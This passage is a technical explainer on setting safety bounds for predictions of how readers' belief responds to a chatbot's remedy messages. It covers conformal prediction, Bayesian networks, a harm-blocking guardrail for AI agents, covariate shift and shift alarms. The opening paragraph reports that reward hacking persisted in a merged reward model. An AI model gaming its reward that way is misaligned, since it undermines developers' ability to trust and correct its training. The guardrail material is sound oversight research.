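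*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains varied components within one reward model and then merges them into a single network. In the paper's tests, the merged network generally resisted reward hacking better than the average of four models that differed only in their seeds, though some hacking remained. The merged network gives only one score, so there is no spread of scores from which to build an interval.

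### Ensemble spread inside conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can turn an ensemble's spread into intervals with guaranteed marginal coverage. The team divides each calibration error by the spread for that person. If m(x) is the ensemble's average predicted rating and u(x) its spread, the nonconformity score is

s(x, y) = |y − m(x)| / (u(x) + c),

where c is a small positive constant. The team takes the k-th smallest score q, as in ordinary split conformal prediction, and gives each new reader the interval

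m(x) − q(u(x) + c) to m(x) + q(u(x) + c).

*Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation* (2026) gives this formula without the constant, for any estimate of uncertainty. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) uses an ensemble's spread to set intervals for radiotherapy doses. The constant matters when members agree closely, because without it, zero spread in the predictions for a reader would give an interval of zero width. *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data* (2026) sets the constant to the median spread.

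Suppose c is 5 points on the belief scale and q turns out to be 4. If the members' predictions for the pharmacist have a spread of 1 point, the margin is 4 × (1 + 5) = 24 points. If the spread for the person who has tried many remedies is 11 points, the margin is 4 × (11 + 5) = 64 points.

The coverage guarantee comes entirely from the conformal step and would hold even if u(x) were unrelated to the prediction errors. The ensemble only determines how wide each reader's interval is relative to the others. As with conformalized quantile regression, the intervals can be narrower on average if the ensemble's spread is larger where the errors are larger.

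Even with marginal coverage, shared errors can make scaled intervals worse than using one margin for everyone. Suppose the ensemble members predict ratings close to 50 for a vulnerable reader, with a spread of 1 point, and the reader actually gives 85. The fixed 40-point margin from the earlier example gives an interval of 10 to 90, which contains the rating. The scaled interval of 26 to 74 misses it and wrongly rules out anything above 80.

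*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) offers a more general version that works with any nonconformity score, including the one from conformalized quantile regression. It fits a model of how large the score is likely to be for each case, accounting for uncertainty about that model where data are scarce, and then calibrates each score's position within the predicted range.

A team can also replace the spread with a second network trained to predict the size of the first network's errors, as the data assimilation work describes. Because the second network learns from real responses, it can detect an error that every ensemble member shares, if the error follows a pattern in the descriptions of people and messages. For a small vulnerable group, there may be too few examples to learn that pattern.

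## Uncertainty from Bayesian deep learning

An ensemble contains only a few trained networks. Bayesian deep learning is meant to account for every possible setting of a network's weights, giving more influence to settings that fit the recorded responses better. The resulting probabilities can apply to a single reader and reflect knowledge from outside the data, but they depend on assumptions about how people respond.

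### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive distribution

Write w for the network's weights and D for the recorded responses. The prior p(w) is a probability distribution over the weights, chosen before seeing the data. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the recorded responses. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior,

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D),

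where dividing by p(D) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To predict a rating y for a new person and message x, the method averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. A range that holds 95% of a posterior distribution is a 95% credible interval.

Ordinary training finds a single setting of the weights. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues explain in *Laplace Redux* (2021) that the usual penalty on large weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so training looks for the peak of a posterior. A fully Bayesian prediction averages the predictions from all possible weight settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it.

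### Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained.

1. Take the trained weights as the most probable ones.
2. Measure how sharply the training loss curves upward around them. A matrix of second derivatives, H, records this curvature.
3. Treat the posterior as bell-shaped, centred on the trained weights, with covariance H⁻¹.

If changing a weight barely affects the loss, many values of that weight fit the data about equally well, so the approximation gives it a wide distribution.

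For a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries. Developers therefore often apply the method only to the final linear layer and leave the rest of the network fixed. This layer receives a list of numbers z, which is the network's internal description of the person and message, and multiplies it by weights θ to get the prediction θᵀz. Uncertainty about θ gives the prediction a spread of

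u(x) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

*RewardUQ* uses this formula for reward models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the same method to a layer of about 512 weights on top of a fixed language model.

When the network predicts ratings whose noise has variance σ², and each weight has prior variance 1/λ,

H = λI + (1/σ²) × (sum of zzᵀ over the training cases),

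where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose z contains two numbers and the final layer predicts how far a rating will be from 50. The training data include 99 readers with z = (1, 0) and 3 with z = (0, 1). The noise and the prior on each weight both have a standard deviation of 20 points. H is then diagonal, with entries 100/400 and 4/400, so H⁻¹ has entries 4 and 100.

| New reader's z | Spread from uncertain weights | Spread with noise added | 95% margin |
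|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), like most training readers | 2 points | 20.1 points | ±39 points |
| (0, 1), like three training readers | 10 points | 22.4 points | ±44 points |
| (0, 3), unlike any training reader | 30 points | 36.1 points | ±71 points |

(The noise variance adds to the variance from the weights, so the first row is √(4 + 400) = 20.1.)

The interval widens for unfamiliar readers, as it should. But once the noise level is set, H depends only on the training readers' descriptions, not their ratings, so the spread would still be 2 points if the network had predicted those 99 readers badly. A vulnerable reader whose description from the fixed layers is also (1, 0) gets the same narrow spread as the other readers with that description.

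### Dropout and sampling

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training. To estimate uncertainty, they leave it on, run the same case many times with different signals off, and use the mean and standard deviation of the predictions.

The spread depends on the share of signals switched off, which the developer chooses. Suppose one signal contributes 30 points to a prediction, and the network scales up the remaining signals to keep the average the same. With 10% of signals off, this signal gives a spread of 10 points. With 50% off and the same weights, it gives 30 points, even though there is no new information about the reader.

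Sampling methods try to draw whole networks from the posterior. Langevin sampling adds random noise to each training step:

new w = w − η × (gradient of U at w) + √(2η) × noise,

where η is the step size and U is minus the logarithm of likelihood times prior. The gradient pulls the weights towards settings that fit well, and the noise keeps them moving among such settings. After a warm-up period, the developer saves the weights at intervals and averages the saved networks' predictions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a more accurate sampling method, but it can take hours on eight data-centre processors even for small image networks.

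Laplace approximations describe only one peak of the posterior, so they may leave out much of the uncertainty. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied small networks whose predictive distribution they could calculate exactly. They drew 200,000 random settings of the inner layer and found the best final layer for each. In some networks with ten inputs, up to 98% of these settings still made a noticeable contribution after training. Different settings could give clearly different predictions for the same new case, but a final-layer approximation would keep only one setting.

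### Credibility and coverage

A 95% credible interval contains the truth with 95% probability according to the prior, the model and the data, but this doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) explain that the probability and the coverage agree on average if the truth is drawn from the prior, the model is right and the posterior is exact. Under these conditions, drawing a truth from the prior and then data from that truth gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing the data first and then a truth from the posterior, so the truth falls inside the interval 95% of the time.

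This averages over possible true values, much as marginal coverage averages over people. Suppose a team estimates how far one group's average rating is above the population's. Its prior for the difference is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, and a small study measures the difference with a standard error of 10 points. The 95% credible interval is then half the measured difference, plus or minus 13.9 points.

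| True difference | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 99% |
| 10 points | 96% |
| 20 points | 78% |
| 30 points | 41% |

The interval's coverage is exactly 95% when averaged over the prior. But if the group is unusually persuadable, the prior pulls the estimate towards the value for ordinary people, and the interval usually misses the true value.

Researchers can check an approximate posterior by simulation. They repeatedly draw true parameter values from the prior, generate data from them, fit the approximation and record whether its interval contains the true values. Cai and colleagues tested this on a posterior they had deliberately made three times too narrow, so that its 95% intervals would contain the truth only about 49% of the time. Their method estimated that the intervals needed to be 3.08 times wider. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) uses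 the same kind of check for models of human cognition. The check can find mistakes in the computation, but it can't show whether real people behave differently from the model, because every simulated person behaves as the model assumes.

With enough data, the prior usually stops mattering. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that if the model is right and has a fixed number of parameters, credible intervals approach their nominal coverage as the data grow. Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, point out that the theorem is little help for modern networks because they often have far more weights than training cases. The prior then still influences the answer, and there is no clear guidance on choosing one for millions of weights.

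### More data with a wrong model

If a model of how people respond is wrong, more data can make its predictions more confident without making them correct. Suppose a team assumes that each further message about an herbal pill raises readers' average belief rating by the same amount. It tests one group of readers after one message and another after two, and finds average ratings of 30 and 32. The model then predicts 48 after ten messages. But belief rises sharply after the fifth message, and the actual average after ten is 70.

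If individual ratings vary by 20 points and the prior is too weak to matter, the 95% credible intervals for the average after ten messages are as follows.

| Readers in each group | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 95 |
| 10,000 | 43 to 53 |
| 1,000,000 | 47.5 to 48.5 |

The smallest study's interval contains the true average of 70 only because it is so wide. The larger studies' intervals exclude 70.

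Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a general version of this. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates around the available model closest to the truth, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how much worse the model predicts the observed kind of data than the truth would. In the example, the steady-rise model can fit the ratings after one and two messages perfectly, so the data provide no evidence against it.

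The interval can also have the wrong width for the quantity it estimates. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) gives an example where a 95% credible interval has only about 56% coverage, even with unlimited data. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), coverage under a wrong model can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

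A neural network can fit many more patterns than a straight line, so it is less likely to be confidently wrong in this way where there are data. But its predictions may depend largely on the prior. Fisher and Marzouk found that when they concentrated the prior on inner layers that all fit the training data equally well, the predictive distribution did not narrow as the network and the data grew in proportion.

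### Bayesian networks under changed inputs

Bayesian neural networks can be much less accurate than ordinarily trained ones when the inputs change, a situation in which researchers had long hoped they would at least become less certain. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared an ordinarily trained image classifier with a Bayesian one sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The Bayesian classifier was over five percentage points more accurate on normal images, but on heavily pixelated images it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary one.

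Their explanation involves inputs that never vary in training. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (value zero). The weights attached to those pixels never affect a training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If a corner pixel lights up later, each sampled network multiplies it by a weight drawn at random from the prior. Ordinary training avoids this by shrinking the unused weights to zero.

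A predictor of human responses could have the same problem. Suppose its input includes a field for recent bereavement, but nobody in the training data was recently bereaved. When a bereaved reader appears, the sampled networks may give widely scattered predictions, while an ordinary network ignores the field. The scatter seems preferable for a safety bound because it warns the team, even if it makes the average prediction worse. But it can't be relied on, since *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo became overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of data with wide networks.

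More recent results favor approximate Bayesian methods, though some perform much better than others. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested nine methods on scoring rodent sleep stages. They trained on ordinary mice and tested on five groups that differed in genetics, laboratory or species. For one of their two network designs, the squared error of the predicted probabilities in the new groups was as follows (lower is better):

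| Method | Error in the new groups |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 24.2 |
| Laplace approximation on the final layer | 24.2 |
| Langevin sampling | 19.4 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 16.2 |

The final-layer approximation made no visible difference. Methods that combined independently trained networks did best overall, probably because they cover several peaks of the posterior. Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty was higher where two human scorers disagreed. No method consistently beat the ordinary network on this test, even with aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separated. This is discouraging for predicting human responses, where disagreement between people is a large part of what the interval has to cover.

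For language models, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares a Laplace approximation added after training with a method that is Bayesian throughout fine-tuning. The Laplace approximation was better calibrated on questions similar to the training data. The fully Bayesian method was better calibrated on three of the four subjects less similar to the training data, but its confidence on those subjects was still off by an average of 11 to 17 percentage points.

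A prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training inputs may help. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) uses such a prior to make uncertainty grow for cases far from the training data, which substantially improved the uncertainty estimates. The method still requires an input that shows how the new person differs from the people in the training data.

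### Single cases and prior knowledge

Despite these problems, Bayesian methods have an advantage over conformal prediction. Their posterior predictive distribution provides the probability that a particular reader will give a rating above 80 after a particular message, which a safety team may want to know. Conformal prediction can't provide this because its guarantees are averages over many people.

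Bayesian methods can also use knowledge that isn't in the calibration data. Suppose none of 100 calibration readers rated the claim above 80. Under exchangeability alone, the chance that a new reader's rating exceeds all 100 others can be as high as 1 in 101. If earlier research found that similar messages convinced 1 in 200 people, and the team gives that research the weight of 200 readers, its estimate becomes 1 in 300. This lower figure is justified only if the earlier research applies to these readers. Research on grief could likewise inform a prediction for a recently bereaved reader, even if the calibration set contained no one like them.

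A team can also use the Bayesian model in conformal prediction, just as it can use an ensemble's spread. *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) describes several versions of this. The conformal step guarantees marginal coverage, but any probability for a particular reader still depends on the model.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious way to use a posterior than averaging over theories of the world. A guardrail looks for a plausible theory that predicts a high probability of harm from an action, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

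Each theory assigns probabilities to the observations and to harm in any situation. Its posterior is proportional to its prior times the probability it assigned to the observations. Suppose harm means a rating above 80, and a team starts with three equally likely theories of how readers respond.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm for this reader | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers judge the evidence | 90% | 0.5% | 0.0045 |
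| Readers defer to confident messages | 9% | 10% | 0.009 |
| People who sleep badly believe in any remedy | 1% | 60% | 0.006 |

The ordinary posterior average is about 2%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the message.

When observations are independent draws from the same distribution, Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Here that is the theory about confident messages, which gives 10%, so the guardrail blocks the message. They prove that, after some finite number of observations, the chosen theory's harm probability is always at least the true one. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so any theory chosen over it must give at least as high a harm probability.

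If the theory about people who sleep badly is true, the real probability is 60%, and the bound of 10% is far too low. The proof shows that such errors eventually stop, but it doesn't give the number of observations required.

The version for dependent data has no waiting period. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all higher-ranked theories. It then uses the highest harm probability among those it kept. If

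α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every time and in every situation.

The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. When that theory generates the data, this quantity never increases on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, which is enough to keep it on the list.

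In the example, each theory has a prior of one third. With δ = 5%, any α below 1.7% is small enough. Setting α to 0.5% keeps all three theories, and the bound is 60%.

### The exploding bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options to earn rewards, without knowing which of ten features made an option valuable. It started with 1,024 possible theories about which features mattered, all equally likely. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

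With a very small α, the guardrail for dependent data was safe but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average, though explosions were sometimes more frequent and sometimes less.

The guarantee itself requires a very small α. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below about 0.00005. The game was also unusually favorable because the true theory was always on the list and the agent could calculate the posterior over every theory.

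### Theories of human response

For belief change, the hardest assumption to meet is that the true theory has a positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior may otherwise never settle. For example, if half of all readers forward a message, but the only theories with positive prior probability predict 30% and 70%, the posterior swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other. In the ten-message example, if every listed theory assumes a steady rise in belief, none predicts the sharp increase after the fifth message, so even the most cautious theory can give a bound that is too low.

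A neural network doesn't automatically meet this assumption. Its weights can usually take a continuous range of values, so any exact setting has a prior probability of zero. A team could instead use a finite list of networks, but one of them would have to give exactly the right probabilities for human responses.

A longer list is more likely to include a good theory but makes the bound less useful. Suppose the true theory has a prior of one in a million. With δ = 5%, the guardrail has to keep every theory with a posterior above one in 20 million. On a long list, at least one theory this improbable will probably predict harm from almost any message, so the bound will be close to 100%.

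The version for independent data also requires every pair of theories to make different predictions about the observations. Two theories might agree on how people respond to messages about sleep remedies but disagree about messages that encourage drinking. If the team has never tested the second kind, no amount of data will show which theory is right. The version for dependent data handles this better because it can keep both theories and use the more alarming one. Provided that the true theory describes these changes, it also allows responses to depend on earlier messages and people to change over time, which would break exchangeability.

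Measurement error is a further difficulty. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when harm is recorded. As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the two. If a reader becomes convinced but reports a rating of 60, the data favor the theory about records. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories until the records first fail, but may later drop the theory about actual harm.

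The posterior also has to be computed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training a predictor to estimate posterior probabilities and using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a safety argument for this kind of predictor. They measure safety against the posterior rather than the real world, and note that the posterior can be mistaken if the model is wrong, the data are too few or the prior is bad. Their argument excludes harm from such honest mistakes. For a predictor of belief change, these would include underestimating how easily an unusual reader can be convinced.

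## Changes in people, questions and time after calibration

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only for cases that are exchangeable with the calibration set. A chatbot may stay in use for years after a team calibrates its intervals. In that time, its users, the subjects they ask about and their opinions can all change, even if the system keeps sending the same messages and nobody adapts to it.

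### Which changes are covariate shift

Calibration cases follow a distribution P, and new cases follow a distribution Q. Under covariate shift, some people and messages x become more or less common, so Q(x) differs from P(x), but the distribution of responses y to each stays the same: Q(y | x) = P(y | x).

| What changes | Example | Covariate shift? |
|---|---|---|
| The people | A team calibrates on a general survey panel, but most users of the chatbot have insomnia | Yes, if the descriptions record what makes the new people respond differently |
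| The questions | Most calibration messages are about sleep, but users start asking about joint pain | Yes, if people respond to each message as before |
| The same people's answers | A television documentary makes readers trust herbal pills more | No |

The classification depends on the network's input. An increase in bad sleepers is a covariate shift if the input records how well each person sleeps. If it doesn't, people with the same description start to give different ratings, and the change looks just like the effect of the documentary.

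### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration people who resemble the new ones. Each person's weight is the ratio of new to old probability,

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

The margin then comes from a weighted version of the usual sorting rule.

1. Give each calibration error the weight w(Xᵢ).
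2. Add the new person with weight w(x), and treat their unknown error as infinitely large.
3. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Go through the errors from smallest to largest, adding up the weights, and stop when the sum reaches 1 − α. The error at that point is the margin.

With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction, which works because each of the n + 1 completed cases is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that a case is the new one is proportional to its weight. The new error is then a weighted random draw from the n + 1 errors, so it falls within the margin with probability at least 1 − α.

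### A group that grows from 5% to 40%

Suppose 5% of calibration readers sleep badly, but 40% of the chatbot's users do. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, study the case where only the shares of known groups change. Each person's weight is their group's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.40/0.05 = 8 for the bad sleepers and 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 for everyone else.

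| | Calibration people | Weight each | Errors above 40 points | Errors above 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sleepers | 50 | 8 | 24 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 0.63 | 76 | 19 |
| Share before weighting | | | 10% | 2.9% |
| Share after weighting | | | 24% | 9.2% |

Without weights, the team would set a margin of about 40 points, which would cover only 76% of the chatbot's users. With weights, a margin of 60 points is enough, because errors above 60 have 9.2% of the weight, or 9.9% after adding a new bad sleeper's own weight. But the wider interval stays at or below 80 only for readers with a predicted rating of 20 or less, whereas the narrower one did so for predicted ratings of 40 or less. The guarantee is also still marginal, and the wider margin covers 98% of the other users but only 80% of the bad sleepers.

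Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few people now determine most of the result. A common formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which gives about 279 people here instead of 1,000. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives a more cautious figure for a team that has only one calibration set. It divides the number of calibration people by the average weight among the share α of new users with the highest weights. In this example that average is 8, so the effective size is 125, close to the 128 people that Marques gives for coverage reliably within five points of 90%. The cautious figure is for the worst case, where the misses fall on the people with the highest weights, and most of them do here.

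The loss is smaller when the growing group stays rare. In Pournaderi's example, a group grows from 0.05% of the calibration population to 1% of new cases. Its members have a weight of about 21, but with a 95% target the effective size shrinks only by a factor of about 5. Pournaderi also proves that no rule for setting the margin can avoid this kind of loss for every possible pattern of errors.

### When the weights are wrong

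The team also has to know the new shares. Bhattacharyya and Barber cite a result by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès that wrong weights reduce coverage by at most half the weights' average absolute error. With two groups, this limit equals the error in the estimated share. If the team thinks 20% of its users sleep badly when 40% do, the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 70%.

When cases have more detailed descriptions, Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish new cases from calibration cases. This requires descriptions of the new cases but not their responses. If the classifier assigns a case a probability p of being new, the case's weight is p/(1 − p). They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They made some kinds of measurement more common among the new cases. With a 90% target,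 ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of the new cases, intervals with the true weights covered 90.8%, and intervals with estimated weights covered 91.0%.

This will probably work less well for people and messages. One of the classifiers gave some cases a 100% probability of being new, which makes their weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 99%. A classifier that uses whole messages could give nearly all of them a probability of 0% or 100%, since a single word can distinguish a message about joint pain from one about sleep.

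Weighting can't provide information about cases that the calibration set leaves out. If the set contains no messages about joint pain, the old probability of such a message is zero and its true weight is infinite, so the method should give the whole scale. In the bad sleepers example, anyone with a weight above 111 would get the whole scale, because their own weight would be more than 10% of the total. The team gets this sensible warning only if its estimated weights reflect how unusual the case is.

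### Evidence that responses change too

Many laboratories have run the same psychology experiments, so psychologists can test whether differences in demographics account for differences in responses. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyzed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses, including that people choose differently when the wording stresses gains rather than losses. For each pair of sites, the researchers used the result at one to build a 95% prediction interval for the result at the other.

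Intervals computed without accounting for differences between sites covered too few results. Adjusting for demographics such as age, gender, education and political ideology didn't fix this, and sometimes made coverage worse because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. People with the same recorded characteristics apparently responded differently at different sites. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

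These intervals were for average effects. An interval for one person's answer is much wider, so a moderate change in the average reduces its coverage less. Suppose the errors on the belief scale are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 25 points, giving a 90% margin of about 41 points. If the documentary then raises everyone's rating by 12.5 points, coverage falls only to 86%. However, the share of ratings above the upper end of the interval rises from 5% to about 13%, so almost all the misses are now on that side. A team concerned about high belief would underestimate the problem if it looked only at total coverage.

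Jin and colleagues also found that, when both kinds of shift were put on a standard scale, the hidden shift in responses was usually smaller than the visible shift in demographics. Intervals that allowed for a hidden shift as large as the visible one had valid coverage and were much shorter than intervals built for the worst case. They caution that the pattern may hold only when sites try to copy one another's procedure, and might fail if one study recruits students and the next recruits middle-aged people. Moving from a paid survey panel to the users of a chatbot seems more like the second case.

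### A bound for any kind of shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit the coverage lost under any shift, including changes in how people respond. Their bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = maximum over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

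It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

The team chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case, without looking at the data. Let Z be the full list of n + 1 cases, and Zⁱ the same list with the new case and the i-th calibration case swapped. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

If the cases are independent, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between case i and the new case. The bound also holds if Z contains only the prediction errors. The errors usually differ less than the full cases do, and a change that doesn't affect them can't affect coverage.

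Suppose the documentary changes the errors as follows, and the errors within each row are spread out as before.

| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 points | 50% | 40% |
| 15 to 40 points | 40% | 40% |
| Above 40 points | 10% | 20% |

The total variation distance is 0.10. With equal weights, the bound guarantees coverage of at least about 70%, while the actual coverage of a 40-point margin is 80%. When all calibration cases come from the same distribution, the factor of two is unnecessary and the bound rises to roughly 80%.

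A team can allow for gradual change by giving recent calibration cases more weight, such as 0.99 for the latest, 0.99² for the one before, and so on. If the distance from the new case grows by at most 0.0001 with each step back in time, the team loses at most two percentage points of coverage. After a sudden change, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of responses collected since. This bound falls below five percentage points after about 300 responses. Weights that fade faster would adapt sooner, but the margin would then be based on fewer people.

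Barber and colleagues tried their method on changes in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020. They calibrated on 1,119 American counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted 1,957 counties elsewhere. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 74.3% of the new counties. Giving more weight to counties with similar demographics in 2016 raised this to 82.0%, and fitting the prediction model with the same weights raised it to 84.0%. Coverage remained below the target, and voters in demographically similar counties still behaved differently.

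A team rarely knows the total variation distance for human responses, because it depends on how the new people respond, which is what the network is supposed to predict. A team with enough new responses to estimate the distance well could recalibrate on them instead. Without new responses, the team has to assume a limit on how much people have changed, and a small error in that limit matters when the target is strict. With a 99.9% target, for example, a distance of 0.01 could raise the miss rate from 0.1% to 1.1%.

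### Using data without responses

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is easier to estimate from samples. This distance between two sets of scores is the smallest average amount by which the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. For example, the distance between errors of 10, 20 and 30 points and errors of 15, 25 and 50 points is (5 + 5 + 20)/3 = 10 points.

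The method works with unlabeled data, meaning descriptions of new people and messages without the responses. Suppose people choose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The network's probabilities give each answer a nonconformity score, so the score of a person's actual answer must lie between the smallest and largest of the five. Taking the smallest score for every new person gives one extreme distribution, and taking the largest gives the other. The method weights the calibration cases to minimize a bound based on the distance between their weighted score distribution and both extremes.

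This bound can be loose because the distance between the two extremes stays the same whatever the weights. On the belief scale, the smallest possible error is 0 and the largest is at least 50 points, so the extremes provide very little information. A narrower pair of distributions often worked better in practice, one using a random answer for each person and the other an answer drawn from the network's own probabilities. This pair relies on the assumption that people's real answers fit the network's predictions at least as well as random answers do, but no better than answers drawn from its probabilities. The assumption can fail if the documentary makes the network confidently wrong, and the failure would not be visible in the unlabeled data.

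The main bound also limits the loss averaged over all values of α from 0 to 1, so the loss at a 90% target could be larger. Correia and Louizos tested the method on image classification and a simple simulated problem, not on human responses.

### How well digital twins transfer

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested twins on later answers to different questions. They used the LISS panel, a long-running survey of Dutch households, in which 6,276 people had suitable records. For each of two tasks, they sampled 500 people, favoring those with more answers. Both tasks used answers from before 2023 to predict answers from 2023 onward. In one, the twins used answers to the panel's regular questionnaires to predict answers to one-off surveys, and in the other they did the reverse.

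On the regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers without any information about the person. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of three models, matched 51.5% when given background facts such as age and household, and 53.6% when also given earlier answers. Accuracy was lowest for people with unusual patterns of answers, so it would probably fall if such people became more common. The questions and the date changed together, so the results don't separate the effect of time from that of new questions.

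In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) used the Twin-2K-500 data to test whether their system's predictions transfer to new people and products. The system learned from 20 people's decisions about whether to buy 20 products, then predicted 30 other people's decisions about 20 other products. Each of the 30 had made these decisions in two survey waves. The system used only seven earlier answers per person, about spending habits and liking for distinctive brands.

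| Prediction | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Twin given the full survey record | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| Twin given the seven selected answers | 62.3% | 62.6% |

People changed 15.0% of their answers between the two waves, but the better twin's accuracy hardly changed. This is mildly encouraging for intervals, since a similar error rate in the second wave suggests that a margin from the first might still have worked. The approach didn't transfer to questions about cognitive biases, where Deng and colleagues found no detectable benefit from personal information.

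Neither study measured coverage. Jia and colleagues measured accuracy, how closely the twins matched the distribution of human answers, and whether they reproduced groups of similar people. Deng and colleagues measured only accuracy. With data from repeated waves, researchers could test coverage directly by calibrating the bounds on the first wave and counting how many responses in the second fall outside them.

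### Monitoring for shift

A team can also look for shift while the system is in use. Barber and colleagues mention conformal tests, developed by Vladimir Vovk and others, that check exchangeability as each case arrives. A simple version works like a series of bets.

Whenever a new reader gives a rating, the team ranks the prediction error for that reader among all the errors so far, including those from calibration. If the cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new error has at most a 10% chance of ranking in the top tenth, whatever the earlier ranks were. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2.4 when an error ranks in the top tenth and by 0.844 when it doesn't. Since 0.1 × 2.4 + 0.9 × 0.844 is just under 1, the stake doesn't grow on average while the cases are exchangeable. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so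 the team can treat a stake of 20 as a warning that the cases may no longer be exchangeable.

These multipliers suit a miss rate of 24%, as in the bad sleepers example. The table shows roughly how long the alarm takes to go off when the team chooses the best multipliers for each shift and has a very large calibration set.

| Shift | New miss rate | Ratings before the alarm | Misses before the alarm |
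|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sleepers go from 5% to 40% of users | 24% | 40 | 10 |
| Coverage drops from 90% to zero for a vulnerable 2% | 11.8% | 1,800 | 210 |

The alarm uses misses as evidence, so it comes only after the first affected readers have seen the message and responded to it. In the second case, the intervals miss about 35 vulnerable people before the alarm. If only one user in 100 gives a rating, collecting 1,800 ratings takes 180,000 users, about 3,600 of whom are vulnerable.

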